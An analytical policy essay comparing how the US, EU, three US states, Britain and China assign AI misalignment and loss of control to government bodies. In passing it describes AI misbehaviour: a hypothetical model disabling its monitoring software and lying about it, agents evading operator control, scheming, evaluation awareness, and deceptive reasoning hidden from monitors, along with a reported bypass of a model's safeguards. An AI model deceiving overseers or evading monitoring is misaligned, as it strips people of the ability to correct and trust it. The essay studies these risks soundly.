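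The Institute led the unclassified tests, which were voluntary for developers. Its list of risks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". Within 180 days it had to seek early access to at least two frontier models. It would then test, among other things, whether the models could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other dangerous models.

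Federal policy did address some risks outside weapons and hacking. In 2024 the president told the Institute, the newest public body available, to test for something close to loss of control. The memorandum assigned classified work to the NSA and the nuclear agency in their own fields, but assigned no one classified work on autonomy. It also required the Institute to write guidance for developers on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but did not require guidance on autonomy. If the Institute found a serious danger, it could send the developer its findings and recommendations.

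This division of work fits the inheritance argument, but the Institute fits less well, because Commerce had set it up inside NIST without waiting for a new law. A government can evidently create a new body quickly if it gives that body little money and no power to compel anyone.

### The Romney framework and bill

One prominent proposal in Congress left out loss of control. In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties proposed a framework for the most advanced models. The framework, outlined in their letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), would have required developers to guard against four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. An agency or a federal coordinating body would have provided oversight.

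In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about uncontrollable AI for many years, sent the senators its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The institute praised the framework but asked them to widen its scope to include the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems. It thought such systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

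The bill that followed in December, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), was limited to CBRN and cyber threats, and its findings relied on statements by the security agencies. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill did not become law.

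Its scope fits the inheritance argument well, since the sponsors chose the risks that security officials had described to them. The proposed office fits less well, because the sponsors thought the job needed a new office even though the government already had agencies for every weapon on the list. Those agencies knew a great deal about weapons but had little authority over companies that train general-purpose models, so they did not fully cover even misuse.

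### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025. The memorandum remained in effect for another 16 months. In June 2025, Commerce gave the renamed testing centre its "demonstrable risks" mandate, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos.

Horizon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about security shortly before the release. On the day of the announcement, Bessent convened the chief executives of the largest banks. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles joined later meetings with Anthropic. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that the White House reportedly held up a plan to give more companies access to the model, partly because computing power was scarce. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and other companies with early access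 used it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

After withdrawing a draft in May, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models have crossed it. The three agencies also had to design the voluntary framework for sharing such models with the government before release. Commerce, acting through NIST, was only one of several offices they had to consult.

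The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

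The order mentions AI agents only in its section on crime, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents" to take data unlawfully. This treats the agent as a tool used by a human criminal. The order makes no provision for an agent that breaks in without being told to, although a model good enough at hacking to worry the NSA would also be capable of that.

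The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, including alignment with human values, under Biden's order to AI security under Trump's. That fairly describes the language, but agencies' tasks changed less, because Biden's order had not given any agency a task on alignment. The table compares the main assignments in the three documents.

| Risk | October 2023 order | October 2024 memorandum | June 2026 order |
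|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy plans tests; Homeland Security studies misuse | Nuclear agency runs tests | No task |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Energy plans tests; Homeland Security studies misuse; Defense commissions a biosecurity study | AI Safety Institute runs unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute plan classified ones | No task |
| Cyberattacks | Commerce writes benchmarks and proposes cloud rules; Homeland Security and Treasury work on defence | AI Safety Institute runs unclassified tests; NSA runs classified ones | Treasury, NSA and CISA set the benchmark; NSA director designates models |
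| Autonomy or evasion of human control | No testing task; Commerce collects results on self-replication | AI Safety Institute runs unclassified tests | No task |

### Control over the government's own systems

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies whose language comes much closer to describing misalignment. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires those agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A misaligned model would lack steerability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. A model that people had lost control of would lack controllability, defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

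Along with these requirements, the memorandum told agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability. It gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and the Defense Department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

All of this applies only to systems the security agencies use themselves. An agency can end a contract or refuse to buy a model, but the memorandum gives it no power to make a developer fix the same model for a hospital or a bank.

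Its idea of control also partly concerns who gives the orders. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or substantially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts that the Defense Department responded in February by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that a federal judge concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. A commander might therefore call a model uncontrollable because its developer can switch it off, an ability that someone worried about misalignment would consider a safeguard.

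The memorandum supports the prediction that officials will address misalignment in terms they already use, here the reliability of military equipment. It also qualifies the earlier suggestion that an agency is slow to restrain a technology it wants for itself. A military buyer has its own reasons to insist that a system obey orders, even if it has no interest in protecting anyone else.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the October 2024 memorandum, including its instruction to test commercial models for autonomy. Neither June document replaced that instruction.

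### The letter of 12 June

The most forceful federal action of the period came from an office that neither document had given a task. Some accounts describe the action as a ban on foreign users and others as a worldwide ban, while Anthropic called it a recall. Accounts also differ on which models were involved. The Brennan Center treats Mythos 5 as the April model, but Mythos 5 was a successor that Anthropic released in June together with Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against hacking.

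On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a report by Bloomberg journalists who had seen a copy, quotes its main demand. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any "foreign person", even one living in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not forbid Americans to use the models.

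According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it complied by disabling both models for everyone worldwide.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the legal instrument as an "is-informed letter". The Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. This one cited two legal grounds, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation aimed at goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries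 such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers the use of both grounds novel. Commerce had written a rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but had never treated a model itself as a controlled item. The Bureau had also taken the view, in three published opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014), that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export law deals with the transfer of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is a service that anyone can call at any time.

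The reason for the letter is less certain than its legal basis. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the method had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Hoefer mentions another report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this with the company.

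The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, but only for Mythos 5. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce removed the remaining controls on both models on 30 June. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory preclearance.

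The restriction on OpenAI's latest model was less formal. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, apparently OpenAI, that limited a model's first release to a small group of partners at the government's request.

The letter is the strongest evidence for inheritance in the federal record, because an old bureau already had a suitable kind of letter and a statute to cite. Commerce stretched both, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. The old law also determined whom the restriction covered. The licence requirement applied only to foreigners because export law is about foreigners, although an American criminal could have exploited a gap in Fable 5's safeguards just as easily.

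The same instrument would work badly against misalignment. If the researcher had found that Fable 5 secretly switched off its users' monitoring software, Commerce might still have called the model an emerging technology and required a licence. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones, the foreigners would have lost access to the faulty model while American hospitals and banks went on using it.

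### The testing centre after Mythos

The civilian testing centre spent the year without stable leadership, even though Leicht and Phillips-Robins regard it as the best place to start with voluntary reviews. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the government hired a new director in April, the month of the Mythos announcement, and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

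The centre received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It also had its third name in three years, CAISSI, which includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics feared this would let politicians influence the findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

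A body without its own statute is easy to rename, underfund or redirect. This matters more for misalignment than for misuse, because the centre was the only body that any of these presidential documents had assigned to test commercial models for autonomy.

However, having been established by statute in 2018 did not protect CISA either. By June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, it had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by a further $700 million. The June order still gave it a central role. The president seems to have assigned work based more on which agency was officially responsible for a subject than on whether it had the staff to do the work. The inheritance argument may therefore need to put more weight on legal responsibility and less on staff and budgets.

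### Whether the risk chose the agency

The Treasury's leading role is hard to explain by inheritance. Horizon reports that the department was not a major force in AI policy before Mythos, and that its AI office, founded in 2025, dealt mostly with the department's own use of AI. Its older office for bank cybersecurity gave it a good claim to take part, but doesn't explain why it should lead a clearinghouse for flaws in all kinds of software. The Brennan Center argues that the Treasury was filling a gap left by the cuts elsewhere, without the expertise for the job.

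Bessent himself is a more likely explanation. He had taken up the issue early and had influence with the president. This explanation is closer to Allison's model of government decisions as the result of bargaining among senior officials than to his model of organisational routines, on which the inheritance argument relies.

The president's decision to pass over the testing centre gives little support to the inheritance explanation, which could have fitted either choice. The centre had been responsible for unclassified cyber testing since 2024, so a supporter of the explanation could have predicted that it would get the new benchmark. Once the NSA got a central role instead, the same supporter could point out that the NSA was older, richer and better equipped for classified work.

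The argument may also have cause and effect the wrong way round, and the type of risk may determine which agencies take the lead. According to Horizon, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were prominent because frontier models were transforming cybersecurity in particular. If a model caused similar alarm about biology, Horizon would expect health and biosecurity offices to play a larger part.

The June order supports the view that governments respond to newly demonstrated capabilities. The government still had agencies for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in 2026, but the order gave them no tasks. Existing agencies covered both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so inheritance can't explain why the president acted on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

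Inheritance is more useful for explaining what happened next. Once Mythos had alarmed the White House, officials could turn to several bodies with relevant powers, and one of those powers was enough to remove a product from the market. No misaligned model had caused comparable alarm by the end of June 2026, so the record up to then can't show how quickly officials would have acted on one, or whether they would have been unable to act because no agency had the relevant powers.

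### Two attempts to use older departments for misalignment

Congress can assign misalignment to an existing department, as Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed, would require the Energy Department to run a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. It would cover loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who operate it, as well as adversaries' use of AI as a weapon. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

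The choice of department follows the first step of the inheritance argument. In 2023 the same two senators had proposed a licensing system under a new independent body, but two years later they chose a department that already had laboratories, supercomputers and scientists with security clearances. Horizon notes that the department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

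But the bill is evidence against a strong version of the argument's later steps. Its sponsors described misalignment in legal language without first restating it as a security breach or a defective product. The Energy Department would still have to work out how to test for scheming, since its experience with warheads offers little guidance.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Off Target* (2026) that misalignment should be treated as a defence problem. The armed forces have long experience with software failures. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing.

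CNAS argues that misalignment needs separate treatment because it behaves differently from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability usually makes an unreliable system better but can make a misaligned one worse. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, improving it may only make it better at finding them. A misaligned system can also pass its tests. In some misalignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. War may make the problem worse because it produces situations that developers did not train for, and because soldiers sometimes need a system to keep secrets or deceive an enemy without deceiving its own side.

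The paper mostly recommends adding duties to existing bodies. It recommends that the testing centre include alignment in its work, and that security agencies run exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model with access to email or code and tries to cause harm without being caught. Congress had already given agencies tasks to which such duties could be added. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to standardise its assessments of AI models and set up a senior committee on advanced AI, and requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them.

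The Defense Department has the authority, staff and an enormous budget, and it knew about misalignment. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, the department accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The obstacle was the department's priorities rather than the lack of an agency to handle the problem.

The government's normal procurement practices could also do harm. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. A procurement officer would ordinarily reject a product with a visible fault, but CNAS warns that if the government penalises models for such reasoning, developers may train them to stop writing it down. That could leave the deception in place and remove one of the few ways to detect it.

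## Laws that give misalignment an institutional home

By late 2026, the European Union and three American states had laws covering AI systems that escape human control. Britain had a government institute that studied the problem, and the Chinese government had warned of it in official guidance. These cases are the most likely to refute the inheritance argument, because they seem to give misalignment the institutional home it lacked in the US federal government.

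How much these laws weaken the inheritance argument depends on how each institutional home came about. A government could assign misalignment to an existing agency, or define it in law as something lawyers already recognised, such as a crime or a faulty product. Either would be consistent with the inheritance argument. A new agency with firm powers over misalignment as such would be much harder to reconcile with it.

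### The EU's product-safety model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is "product safety legislation at heart", according to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. It treats AI systems as products that must be safe and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones.

Like the American accident regulators, European product law deals with harm that nobody intended. A company that sells toys, lifts or medical devices in the EU must make sure they meet common safety requirements. If a toy's battery catches fire, the manufacturer is responsible for the hazard, and the authorities can take the toy off sale. In principle, a misaligned AI system fits product law far better than criminal law or export control.

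The product-regulation model still fit general-purpose AI awkwardly, because its rules depend on what a product is for. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not, but the proposal had no specific rules for a model that could do both jobs. Ziosi and colleagues find a similar difficulty in technical standards. Most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models, and a safety assessment normally starts by defining the system's intended use. That is easy for an insulin pump, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

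After ChatGPT appeared, EU lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce those risks. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Bank regulators had used the term "systemic risk" for decades, and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already required the largest online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services.

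### Where the EU's wording on alignment came from

The EU AI Act refers to misalignment most clearly in *Recital 110*. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duty by itself. This one lists dangers that "international approaches" had so far identified, including intentional misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

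That phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act the following month. The phrase did not come from product law, so diplomats seem to have brought misalignment into the Act, whose structure came from laws on products such as toys and lifts.

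The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published in July. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to CSET, these providers must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code lists misalignment as one possible cause of loss of control. Providers must reduce any risk that is too high and reassess the model until every risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must look for wider risks, such as major accidents and harm to democratic processes.

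The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to a statement by its chairs that the Future of Life Institute republished. The Act's duties are binding, so a company that refuses to sign the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risks some other way. But it could dispute whether loss of control is a systemic risk, because the Code lists the four risks and the Act's binding articles do not.

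The order in which the rules took effect is a problem for a simple version of inheritance, which would predict that the rules most like existing product law came first. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the bans on certain uses of AI to February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models to August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due a year later, but the EU postponed some of them to 2027 and 2028, as the Ukrainian news site Inshe.tv notes. These include the duties on high-risk systems, the part of the Act most like traditional product safety. A frontier developer therefore had to start assessing systemic risks more than two years before a maker of hiring software had to meet the Act's main requirements.

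The EU also applied the same binding duties to the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control on the same day, so it did not regulate catastrophic misuse before catastrophic misalignment.

The backgrounds of the people who drafted the Code may explain this better than any agency's history does. Product inspectors working alone might well have written a different list. The chairs describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also led the International AI Safety Report and had warned publicly about losing control of AI.

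### The AI Office

The Commission created the European AI Office in early 2024, and the Office now enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission put the Office, which had its own AI safety unit, inside the directorate-general that already dealt with telecommunications and online platforms. Mahoney and Thelen would call this layering. The EU had to write new powers into law but did not have to found a separate agency.

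The Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents, test a model, and ask its provider to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers from August 2026, and the Office has since opened an investigation into an attack by OpenAI's agents, as Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script*.

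In the earlier example, a model switched off its monitoring program and then lied about it. In the United States, CAISI could only warn the developer and suggest changes. The AI Office could test the model itself and, if the results gave serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, ask for a fix under threat of a fine. It could act before anyone was harmed, without having to describe the deception as a security breach or false advertising.

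This comes close to refuting the prediction that misalignment enters law only in familiar terms. The prediction narrowly holds because the Office would still have to show a systemic risk, which is a broad and fairly old category. It would need reason to think that the model could cause harm on a European scale, so an agent that deletes one company's backups wouldn't qualify. Still, for the most capable models, the EU has built much of the institutional home that the US federal government lacks.

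### Lobbying in Brussels

In November 2023, a few weeks before the final deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed the general-purpose rules, proposing codes of conduct in place of binding duties on foundation models. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had warned that strict rules would hurt European developers. If the three governments had won, the duty to assess weapons and hacking would have been dropped along with the duty to assess loss of control.

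Opposition to the Code was similarly broad. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter that names loss of control, but objected to the rest of the Code.

If any company tried to get loss of control removed, it failed. The first draft, in November 2024, named both loss of control and large-scale discrimination. The final version kept loss of control but took discrimination off the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

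That outcome is awkward for the inheritance argument as well. Europe has decades of discrimination law and public bodies to enforce it, and loss of control had neither. Perhaps the drafters thought existing law and agencies already covered discrimination, so the Code didn't need to. If so, having an existing agency can keep a risk out of new rules as easily as bring it in, which would also fit the small number of US documents on environmental harm.

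### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same core template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's came first, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

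- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these categories and thresholds almost word for word.

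The clause on murder and theft uses a familiar list of crimes but does not require that a person committed them. It covers an agent that empties thousands of bank accounts without instructions, because a person who did the same thing would be guilty of theft. This is the best example in any of the four jurisdictions to support the prediction that misalignment enters law in older terms.

The approach is weak where a crime depends on what the offender was thinking, as many do. Suppose a model that controls drug pumps in several hospitals gives 60 patients fatal doses. A nurse who did that on purpose would be a murderer, but one who misread a chart would not. The laws don't specify which nurse the model should be compared with. The clause on evading control, which draws least on older law, avoids this problem because it doesn't require a crime.

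Elsewhere in the bill, California's lawmakers did use a familiar word, "malfunctions", for loss of control. Their findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". The International AI Safety Report had grouped the same three risks together eight months earlier.

On cyberattacks, the definition reverses the usual priority of misuse over misalignment. It covers an attack that an AI system carries out alone, whether or not a criminal started it, but seems to exclude one in which a criminal directs the system through each step, because the criminal is supervising it. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, had also covered a model that gave someone precise instructions for a cyberattack.

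Misuse also gets an exemption based on marginal risk. The definition excludes information from a model if people can already find it, in much the same form, somewhere other than a foundation model. Officials can apply this exemption to a recipe for nerve gas by comparing it with what is in a library, but the laws set no similar baseline for misalignment, such as a model that evades control.

### What the state laws require

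The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, so a developer must have a plan for misalignment before it sells a model.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 53 narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system has no duty to reduce it. This is slightly too harsh, because a company that had promised in its framework to withdraw a dangerous model would break the law by leaving it in use. But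 the company decides what to promise, and a cautious lawyer would keep the promises vague. This weakness affects bioweapons and loss of control equally, so the state laws are no firmer on misuse than on misalignment.

The definition spread partly because of political pressure. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised on a version that took much of California's text. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, Illinois lawmakers followed the same model "at the urging of industry lobbyists", who wanted a de facto national standard.

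New York's original definition of "critical harm" covered only CBRN weapons and autonomous conduct that would be a crime. The state added the clause on evading control when it adopted California's wording. Pressure for a lighter and more uniform law therefore broadened the definition to cover more of misalignment, which makes it harder to use lobbying to explain why governments regulate misuse first. The companies probably cared much more about facing one set of rules than about which risks the rules named. Lobbying does seem to have affected how much the laws demand, since the template that the industry promoted lets developers choose their own safeguards.

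### Emergency managers and bank supervisors

None of the three states gave the work to an agency that specialised in AI. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for wildfires, earthquakes and floods. The Office receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of large developers' findings on catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks the rules. In Illinois, the Attorney General splits similar duties with the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

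Assigning misalignment to an emergency office makes some sense, because such offices already handle hazards that have no culprit, such as earthquakes, and their staff are used to acting on incomplete warnings. But under SB 53, California's office cannot make a developer repair or withdraw a model. If a developer found that its model had switched off a monitoring program during internal use, the office might read about it in a quarterly summary and be able to do little else.

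New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further by creating an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, notes that the office will be able to write rules. Large developers will have to share the cost of running the office and file a statement with it every two years. Privately held developers must name in that statement anyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Banks are used to similar requirements. The office will have legal authority and funding, and if it hires people who understand frontier models, it will be the closest thing any American state has to an institutional home for misalignment.

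Illinois instead borrowed the audit from finance. From 2028, large developers there must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they have complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that there may be few qualified candidates. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI researchers may never have done an audit.

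### Britain's institute without a statute

Britain created a new body instead. The government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then nine months old. Neither the institute nor the department had previously been responsible for weapons control or policing.

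In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It introduced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On its own, the announcement suggested that Britain had moved to a misuse-first approach.

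The institute kept working on misalignment after its name changed. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other machines. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside alignment research. Its own staff continued to study alignment and control, which means limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its operators. This work, like the American centre's work on cheating agents, is a reason not to infer much from a change of name.

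A supporter of the inheritance argument could say that the institute studied both risks because it had no older mission to narrow its view, but the choice of leaders explains this at least as well. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who led the taskforce, had published an essay on the dangers of "God-like AI" two months before his appointment, so he was likely to ask about loss of control in any government role.

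The institute has staff and a large budget by international standards, but no statutory powers. It can publish its findings and advise ministers, but it relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, and it can't fine them or block a release. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law.

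### China's internet regulator

China is the best example of an existing agency determining which AI risk a government regulates first. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the country's internet, led the drafting of China's first binding AI rules. They covered recommendation algorithms from March 2022, deepfakes and other synthetic media from January 2023, and public chatbots and image generators from August 2023. The rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the state.

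The Cyberspace Administration also reused its instruments. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and enter its algorithms in a register that the agency had set up for recommendation systems. So China fits the prediction about copied instruments, as New York and Illinois do.

In September 2021, an expert committee under China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI, which said that people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. The norms had little legal force. Still, officials concerned with research ethics were writing about control in the same period that the internet regulator was writing rules about content. Both groups answered to the same leadership, so this contrast is better evidence for institutional inheritance than most comparisons between countries.

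China added loss of control to its security guidance in September 2024, when a national cybersecurity standards committee, guided by the Cyberspace Administration, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers flawed models, bad data, cyberattacks and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In its discussion of ethics, it also warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

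The second version, in September 2025, gave the subject more prominence by making the prevention of loss of control one of the framework's principles. It also recommended safeguards that would let people intervene or shut down a system in an extreme situation. Ziosi and colleagues count it among recent regional efforts to improve risk management for frontier AI. Both versions are guidance, so developers face no penalty merely for ignoring their recommendations on loss of control. But Chinese regulators sometimes turn such guidance into technical standards that companies find hard to avoid.

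Legislation has moved more slowly. In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time, effective January 2026. The new article supports AI research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but does not mention loss of control. China was still preparing a comprehensive AI law in the summer of 2026, according to Inshe.tv, which was relaying another Ukrainian outlet's report.

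China's leaders gave the Cyberspace Administration its powers because they wanted tight control over what people said online, so they might have regulated content first whichever office had drafted the rules. The regulator's history and the leadership's priorities both predict that content rules would come first, so we can't tell from the order of the rules which one explains it.

### Comparing the four

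The table treats the three American states as one case because they share a definition.

| Jurisdiction | Lead body | Its older task | First risk regulated | Treatment of misalignment | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, a new part of the European Commission | None of its own; its directorate handled telecoms and online platforms | Manipulation and other banned uses | The Code names loss of control among four risks | Binding duty to assess and reduce systemic risks; the Code is voluntary |
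| California, New York and Illinois | Emergency agencies in California and Illinois; a new office in New York's financial regulator | Disasters; banks and insurers | Weapons, autonomous crimes and evasion of control, all in the same law | Autonomous conduct that would be a crime, and evasion of control | Binding duties to publish and follow a plan and to report incidents |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 | None | None in a frontier AI statute | Research and voluntary testing | None |
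| China | Cyberspace Administration | Online content | Content on recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbots | Warnings and recommended safeguards in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks | Binding for content; guidance for loss of control |

Only China clearly fits the prediction that the first risk a government regulates should differ with the agency in charge. The EU's bans on manipulation suit its tradition of protecting consumers and fundamental rights. But the Commission proposed them nearly three years before the AI Office existed, so the Office can't have chosen them. Britain has no rules to examine.

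The American states contradict the prediction that an agency's mission determines where the rules begin. A bank supervisor and two emergency agencies received the same list of risks in nearly the same words. New York's financial regulator is responsible for a law on bioweapons and escaping models, whereas the prediction implies that the state would have started with something like AI-assisted fraud.

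This is probably because legislators wrote the state laws and then looked for an office to receive the reports, whereas in China the regulator wrote the rules itself. The prediction might therefore hold only for rules that an agency drafts. New York will provide a test once the new office starts making rules. If those rules add little to the statute except demands about financial crime, the agency's history will have mattered.

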